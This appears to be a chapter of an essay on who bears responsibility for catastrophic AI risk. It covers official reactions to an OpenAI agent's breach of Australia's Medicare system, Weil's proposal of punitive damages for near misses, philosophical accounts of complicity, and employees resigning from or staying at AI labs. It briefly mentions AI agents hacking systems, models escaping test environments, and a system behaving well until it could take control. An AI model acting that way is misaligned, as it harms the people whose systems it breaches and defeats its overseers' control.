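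Australian officials judged OpenAI's conduct separately from the damage it caused. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" but the incident utterly unacceptable, and said a taskforce would investigate whether it was illegal (Xinhua, *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable*, 2026). Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable" (Fortune, *'Expressed my disappointment'*, 2026). He raised it in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman about the slow disclosure (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026).

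Zimmerman would want them to judge it this way. The agent might have reached something more sensitive, and OpenAI deserves little credit that it didn't. The delay is different, because once OpenAI knew about the breach, the company could choose when to report it. Disclosure therefore depended on luck less than any other part of the affair, and officials were right to make so much of it. Emails and texts later showed delays by the government too, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

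### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way to make such incidents expensive enough to discourage catastrophes. Tort law lets people sue for harm that others have caused them, which in principle gives companies a reason to take care. But Weil sees two obstacles to using it against catastrophic risk from AI.

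Victims would usually have to prove negligence by identifying a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm. Weil explains in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of his paper, that current American law doesn't treat a decision not to build the system as such a precaution. He would instead apply strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. American courts already apply it to some abnormally dangerous activities, and Weil compares advanced AI to one of them, blasting with dynamite.

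The second obstacle is that nobody can sue after extinction. Even a disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt the company responsible and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the company would lose no more money by killing ten million. Weil proposes using punitive damages, which courts can award on top of compensation, to charge a company for the larger risk in advance, when it causes a smaller harm of a related kind.

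A simple calculation shows the idea. Suppose a type of system has a 1 percent chance of causing a small accident and a 0.01 percent chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people. If we value each life at $10 million, the disaster would cost $10 trillion, and the expected cost is:

0.0001 × $10 trillion = $1 billion

To make the company face that cost in advance, a court would have to award the following sum after a small accident:

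$1 billion / 0.01 = $100 billion

The company then has a 1 percent chance of losing $100 billion, an expected loss of $1 billion. Under this rule, it would pay for deaths that did not occur, even if the accident harmed almost no one.

Weil would allow such damages only to the extent that the best precautions against the small harm would also reduce the risk of the large one. The incidents of 2026 are plausible candidates, because stronger isolation and monitoring might have prevented them and would also help contain a more capable system that was trying to escape. Bad tax advice from a chatbot would be a much weaker case.

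American law would have to change first. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and no court has based them on harm that might have happened but didn't. Weil thinks judges could make these changes but that legislation is more likely to succeed. Legislation could also set the rules before the first case, which would matter if AI advanced too quickly for courts to keep up.

Damages also can't exceed what a company can pay. Valued in the same way, the lives of 8.2 billion people come to $82,000 trillion. If a company worth $2 trillion had a 1 percent chance of causing a near miss, its expected damages would be at most $20 billion. That would cover an extinction risk of about one in four million. Weil's method could still make such a company much more careful, but it can't come close to charging for a risk of several percent.

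A more basic limitation is that some catastrophes may come without warning. In an online discussion of his proposal, Weil conceded that it wouldn't work very well if developers expected near misses to be rare. If a system behaved perfectly until it could take control, there would be no earlier harm for a court to award damages for. Partly because of limits like these, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators can act. Weil disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), arguing that liability directly addresses the problem that developers impose risks on other people.

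The proposal also reintroduces luck. If Elm, Fir and Hazel run equal risks and only Elm has a near miss, Elm pays all the damages. This is fair in one sense, since each company faced the same chance of paying, but Fir and Hazel were just as reckless and keep their profits. Weil's plan for compulsory liability insurance would help. A developer would have to find an insurer willing to cover it before training or releasing an advanced system, and the required cover would grow with the system's dangerous capabilities. The three companies would then pay similar premiums before anyone knew which would be unlucky. However, insurers would never have to pay out for extinction, so their premiums would reflect that risk only if near misses already led to large payouts.

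Companies might also respond by preventing or hiding near misses without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil recognises the first danger, which is why he wants damages to depend on how closely the two risks are connected. Hiding near misses may be the more immediate problem. Anthropic found its four incidents by searching its own records, and it would have had much less reason to search if each discovery could cost billions of dollars. A workable version of the proposal would need a legal duty to report such incidents, and far heavier damages for companies that conceal them than for those that disclose them.

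## The responsibility of the people who work for a developer

A company pays damages and insurance premiums, but it can't train or release a system without the people who work for it. In the autumn of 2026, some of these people resigned publicly with warnings, while others gave much the same warnings and kept their jobs. Both groups had to decide how much of their employer's responsibility they shared.

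### The problem of many hands

Suppose that Elm, the invented company whose system killed a million people, had 3,000 employees. One engineer cleaned the training data, another made a calculation more efficient, and a lawyer checked the contract for the chips. The board approved the release by seven votes to none, so even a director can say that her vote changed nothing. Each person's part looks too small to make them responsible for the deaths, although the deaths resulted from their combined work.

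The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government officials. One common solution is to hold whoever is at the top responsible, but this excuses subordinates who knew what they were doing. Another is to blame the organisation as a whole, but then no individual has to answer. Thompson preferred to judge officials individually, by what they had contributed, what they knew and whether they could have refused. He didn't accept "someone else would have done it" as an excuse.

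A part that is small compared with the whole can still be large. Cedar, one of the invented companies in an earlier example, had a share of the risk that came to about 404 million expected deaths, and 5,000 people owned or worked for it. An equal division would give each of them:

404,000,000 / 5,000 = 80,800 expected deaths

Dividing responsibility equally is crude, but someone with a hundredth of the average share would still have about 800. It's also doubtful that responsibility divides like this at all, since two men who push a third off a cliff are each fully responsible for his murder.

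The philosopher Christopher Kutz rejects the division in his book *Complicity* (2000). He argues that someone who intentionally takes part in what a group does is accountable for the harm the group causes, whether or not her own part made a difference. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and the firestorm would have killed about as many people if any one crew had not flown. Hardly any of the airmen would be accountable if people were accountable only for the difference they make, but Kutz thinks they were, because each meant to do his part in the raid.

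People who are accountable in Kutz's sense can deserve different amounts of blame. A navigator has less to answer for than the commander who planned the raid, and survivors may expect more from both than a historian would. Joining a group makes someone complicit only if the group does something wrong. If a developer is justified in building its next system, its staff have no wrong to be complicit in. The rest of this section therefore matters most if the developer's defence fails, or if an employee can't tell whether it does.

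### Grading complicity

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the political philosopher Robert Goodin proposed grading complicity by how bad the main wrong is, how freely and knowingly the person contributed to it, and how much she contributed. The size of her contribution depends on factors such as whether the wrong could have happened without it, whether she helped plan the wrong, and whether she could still reverse what she did. The three main factors roughly multiply, so someone who contributed without any knowledge or choice deserves no blame, however bad the result was. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose adds blame.

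The main wrong is the same for everyone at a developer, so differences between people come from the other factors. For four typical people, the grading might look like this:

| | Executive | Capabilities researcher | Safety researcher | Investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the danger | High | Varies with seniority | High | Often second-hand |
| Role in planning | Sets the course | Usually small | Advises | None without a board seat |
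| Contribution | Can stop a release | Makes systems more powerful | Makes them safer, and easier to sell | Pays for computing power |
| Shares the aim of building them | Yes | Usually | Sometimes | Wants the profit |

The executive bears the most responsibility because he can stop a release without persuading a superior, and because people report dangers to him so that he can act on them.

Under Kutz's principle, a capabilities researcher, who makes models more powerful, is accountable for what the company does with her work. She will often say that the company could replace her within a month, which reduces the difference she makes but doesn't remove her accountability. She is also unusually free to leave, because other employers want her skills. An engineer whose right to stay in the country depends on his job has a better excuse, as does a new recruit who hasn't seen the internal evidence.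 Nolan reports that Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", so employees with more influence also seem to know more.

An investor's contribution depends on when and how she invests. Someone who puts a billion dollars into a young company may make its next model possible, but someone who buys a few shares from another shareholder gives the company nothing directly. An investor's responsibility also depends on what she was told. Carlsmith cites some evidence that early investors in Anthropic got the impression that it was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. An investor who relied on that impression is less responsible than one who buys shares today, after the company's own researchers have said that the technology could kill everyone.

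The safety researcher's responsibility is the hardest to assess. She may work only to reduce the danger, but a model that passes her tests is also easier to release. Lepora and Goodin discuss aid workers in a similar position. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, many of the killers fled to refugee camps across the border, where they took control of food supplies and regrouped. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew to avoid helping them. Other aid groups stayed because refugees would have died without them. Lepora and Goodin treat complicity as a reason against taking part that other reasons can outweigh. On their view, an aid worker who stayed could be complicit in a wrong and still have done the right thing, if she did enough good.

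The comparison is too favorable to the safety researcher in one respect. The aid workers hadn't created the militias and couldn't have dissolved them by leaving. A developer's staff together make the thing that endangers people, and if all of them left, the danger from that company would end.

### Leaving in protest

Jacob Coxon was a capabilities researcher who worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a vast body of text. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his resignation statement, in which he accuses both companies of acting irresponsibly but doesn't accuse their staff of this. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while those at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe they must win the race themselves because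 nobody else will act responsibly.

If Coxon is right, Anthropic's staff bear more responsibility than OpenAI's under Lepora and Goodin's test of knowledge, though people who understand a danger are also more likely to do something about it. OpenAI's staff could hardly plead ignorance when colleagues and rivals publish warnings so often. Coxon's charge against OpenAI is also one man's impression of a large company, and it can't fit everyone there. OpenAI's chief scientist signed the July employee statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Fortune (2026).

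Coxon also wrote that trying to solve alignment at speed "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". He thought there was a better one. OpenAI agents had recently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and he believed such warnings made it more feasible for American developers to agree on a slower pace. He added that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He asked researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions, which they can do without resigning. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, not fake.

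David Robinson criticized how OpenAI works more than what its people believe. He had spent three and a half years there and written the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, he described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. But he wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error" and rushes between launches without taking the care he thinks is necessary. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He later told a radio interviewer that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech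 culture*).

This is a case of the problem of many hands in which nobody means harm. If Robinson is right, good people who do their own jobs well can still produce a reckless release, because the schedule leaves nobody enough time to check how the parts fit together. The people who set the schedule would then bear most of the blame.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure that its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. In the same week, as Constantin notes, the company cancelled the launch of a new version of its Astra model because the model had failed OpenAI's own safety tests. That is evidence in the company's favour, since cancelling a launch costs money. But it doesn't fully answer Robinson, because a company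 can stop a model that fails its tests and still allow too little time to design good tests.

Five days after Robinson's essay, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped create modern AI, asked others to follow. His open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), is addressed to the researchers he trained and those who trained on his work. Bengio says he isn't judging people who stay, and that they have real reasons to, since a developer's staff have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the claims that America must beat China and that each company must beat the others, because he thinks none of them is ready to build AI safely.

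Bengio also quotes Sam Altman telling the United Nations Security Council, "We have a choice in front of us." An executive who says this can't easily claim that competition left him no choice, although Bengio accepts that shareholders and rivals do constrain chief executives.

The letter is weaker as advice to any particular person. Bengio writes that no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable, but taken literally this would rule out his own research, since any powerful AI carries some risk. He is also recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work, and he says it lacks time and people. None of this makes him wrong, and a researcher who would do as much good at LawZero has little reason to stay where she is. But he doesn't show that the companies would become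 safer without her. If the most worried people leave first, those who remain will on average be less worried, and they will decide what to release.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he describes a dilemma faced by many safety researchers he knows. If they stop, less conscientious people may take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. He resolved it by joining METR, the nonprofit that reviews developers' models and risk reports. He doubts that governments will be willing to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see how fast it is advancing. Someone who knows where a developer's evidence is weak could be particularly useful to an organisation that checks it, so people who leave can still use what they learned inside.

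### The case for staying

Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models, including the document that describes how they should behave. He thinks the company has a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important role in it, and that everyone who works there "should face this fact directly". He also thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He joined because he thought it might be the best way for him to help.

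Carlsmith takes seriously one objection to his own role, that a rule such as "do not take over the world" is easy to write but building a model that obeys it is hard. If most of the danger comes from models that ignore their instructions, better instructions won't help much. He replies that even an obedient model could do terrible damage by following badly written instructions, and that good instructions could make it harder for people to misuse a model to seize power. He expected to learn a lot at Anthropic about whether his ideas for aligning superintelligence would work in practice. Still, his reasons support his job much better than they support making models more powerful.

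Holden Karnofsky makes a more general argument. He co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and joined Anthropic in 2025. That July, he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that humanity's handling of AI deserved a score close to zero out of ten. He agreed that if every developer secretly wanted to slow down, racing would be wrong in the way littering is wrong. But he thought that too many developers didn't believe in the risks or didn't care about them, and that these developers would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew and would find it easier to recruit. He expected that if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly and the world would be worse off overall.

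Karnofsky sees three ways a leading developer can reduce the risk. It can invent safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy. It can gain a reputation for responsibility that helps it recruit, so that rivals have to compete on safety too. And it can tell the public what it learns from running some of the world's most capable models. His model for the first is a campaign, funded by Open Philanthropy, to persuade companies to buy only cage-free eggs. Activists won pledges from companies far more easily than they could have won new laws, because the change was cheap, and he estimates that companies have kept at least about half of them. He says this makes the situation better but not good, and that reaching a really low level of risk would take government policy.

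The cage-free campaign is an odd precedent for joining a developer, because its activists pressured food companies from outside. It does support devising cheap safety measures. People can do that work in many places, but a company that already uses a measure may be better able to show rivals that it is affordable.

Events since the interview have also weakened his description of the other developers. Constantin reports that by October 2026, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down and Altman had backed the plan. These statements may not lead to action, but staff who justify their jobs by saying that rivals would never slow down now have to check whether that is still true, and to press their own company to test it.

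Karnofsky doesn't present himself as neutral. He is married to Anthropic's president, so he has a large financial stake in the company, and he said people wouldn't have seen him as independent even if he had worked at a nonprofit. He doesn't think everyone concerned about safety should work at Anthropic, and he acknowledged that its balance between competing and caring about safety might not last.

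Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks stayed at Anthropic and publicly confirmed much of what Coxon had said. Fortune lists Hubinger's support as one of the things that set this resignation apart from earlier ones. A company can dismiss a departing critic as disgruntled or out of date, but this is much harder when the head of its alignment research agrees with him. Hubinger's support could have this effect only because he had stayed, but it would have had less effect if nobody had resigned. The two choices may therefore have worked better together than either would have alone.

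Warning of a risk doesn't make it permissible for Hubinger and Marks to carry on, any more than it does for the hypothetical executive who admits a 10 percent risk and releases her system anyway. But they have a better defence than she does, because their own work is meant to reduce the danger.

### Three separate questions

Carlsmith separates three questions about working for a developer: whether the company does more good than harm, whether a particular employee does, and whether it is permissible for her to take part. People often argue about whether to work for a developer as if the answer depended only on the first.

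He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he adds that this thought experiment can mislead unless we also imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Many of the people best able to make AI safe now work there, so without Anthropic, safety teams elsewhere in the industry might be stronger.

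The answer for one employee can be different. Suppose that a company raises the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point, and that a safety researcher there lowers it by 0.01 points compared with whoever would otherwise have her job. Her work saves this many lives in expectation:

0.0001 × 8,200,000,000 = 820,000

Suppose a company adds 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, and an employee's work there removes 0.01 points. That is a great deal of good, but if her presence also makes the company 1 percent better at the activities that add to the risk, for example by attracting other talented recruits or reassuring customers, she adds back the 0.01 points and her net effect is zero. Carlsmith's rule of thumb is that an employee usually strengthens whatever her employer is already doing, so she should expect to do harm at a harmful company unless her own work clearly reduces the danger.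 A capabilities researcher may do harm even at a company that lowers the total risk, if her main effect is to speed up the race between developers.

A researcher should also consider what else she could do. If she lowers the risk by 0.01 points at a developer but could lower it by 0.02 points at an independent laboratory, she has a strong reason to move, even though she does good where she is.

Even if a person's work for a developer does good overall, taking part may still be impermissible. An accountant who joins a gang of fraudsters and steers them towards richer victims may reduce the suffering they cause, but each victim can still complain that she helped to rob him. Carlsmith accepts that this is a further question. He has a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows, including Hubinger, are right to work at AI companies, and says he would think the same of some people even at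 more harmful institutions. He doesn't offer a full argument for this.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay thought it read like a complete justification for *not* working at Anthropic, and accused him of contorting his reasoning to defend a job he knew to be unconscionable. The reader added that he had ignored the obvious alternative of campaigning for an international treaty. Another reader replied that Carlsmith had simply weighed the objections differently. The treaty suggestion is the stronger criticism because it doesn't depend on guessing what he believed.

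Contractualism offers some of the missing argument. A researcher who tests models for deception can tell each person the company endangers that her work makes them safer, and they would have little reason to object to it. The accountant can't say this to the people she helps to rob. A capabilities researcher can say it only if she claims that her company is safer than its rivals, and that claim has to be true. Whether it is permissible to work for a developer therefore seems to depend on the job at least as much as on the employer. A researcher can also lose this justification when her job changes, as when managers ask the deception researcher to spend her time making a model pass its tests before a launch date.

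### What staying requires

On Kutz's view, even a researcher with a good justification remains accountable for what the company does with her help, so its other decisions are her concern too. She should at least find out what they are. If she supports regulation, for instance, she should know whether the company is lobbying against it, and object if it is.

An employee also needs to be free to speak publicly. Carlsmith settled what he could publish before he started at Anthropic. He needs the company's approval to write about his work there, but can otherwise publish his own views, including on AI, if he makes clear that he isn't speaking for the company. He also expects subtler pressures, such as lack of time and the awkwardness of criticising colleagues, and says that being unable to write as he wants would be a strong reason to leave. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI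 in 2024, gave constraints on publishing as one of his reasons, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

Agreements not to criticise a former employer are a more direct obstacle. Anthropic used to have secret agreements of this kind, which Carlsmith calls bad. It has stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, was prepared to lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth rather than sign one. Most people wouldn't do that, so a company that wants honest warnings shouldn't make them so expensive.

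Employees don't have to publish everything they know. A detailed description of how a model escaped its test environment, for example, might help someone attack other systems. Carlsmith also doesn't think he has a duty to comment on every decision he disagrees with. But employees have a much stronger duty to speak when the public would otherwise believe something false about a serious danger. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, while he hears the same people express fear in private. If that is accurate, they give voters and regulators a mistaken picture of what the experts think.

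Money makes it harder to judge one's employer fairly. Staff often receive shares that vest only after they have worked for a set time. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested, and so no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Giving up the money removes one reason to doubt that he believes his arguments, though it doesn't make them better. As a precaution, Carlsmith arranges his spending and savings so that he could comfortably leave his job or see AI companies' shares fall. He points out that the conflict is sharpest for people with influence over safety decisions, because they can trade safety against the value of their own shares. Outside investors have the same financial interest but can't make decisions such as cancelling a safety test. It would make sense for a developer to pay the people who approve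 its releases in something other than shares, or at least to publish how much they stand to gain.

A person should also decide in advance what would make her leave. Bengio's letter explains why. For years, he writes, he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing the work he loved, and assumed that others would fix any catastrophic risks in time. Someone in that state of mind can find an excuse for each new disappointment. Carlsmith says that if he comes to think joining was a mistake, he hopes to admit it and leave. This is sincere, but it relies heavily on his later judgement, which is what a salary and friendly colleagues are most likely to affect.

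More specific conditions for leaving would be harder to explain away. A safety researcher might resolve to leave if the company releases a model before finishing a test it promised to run, if managers twice overrule her written objections without giving reasons, or if she spends most of a year on work that mainly helps the company ship faster. She could give the list to a friend who owns no shares in the company and ask him to review it with her every six months.
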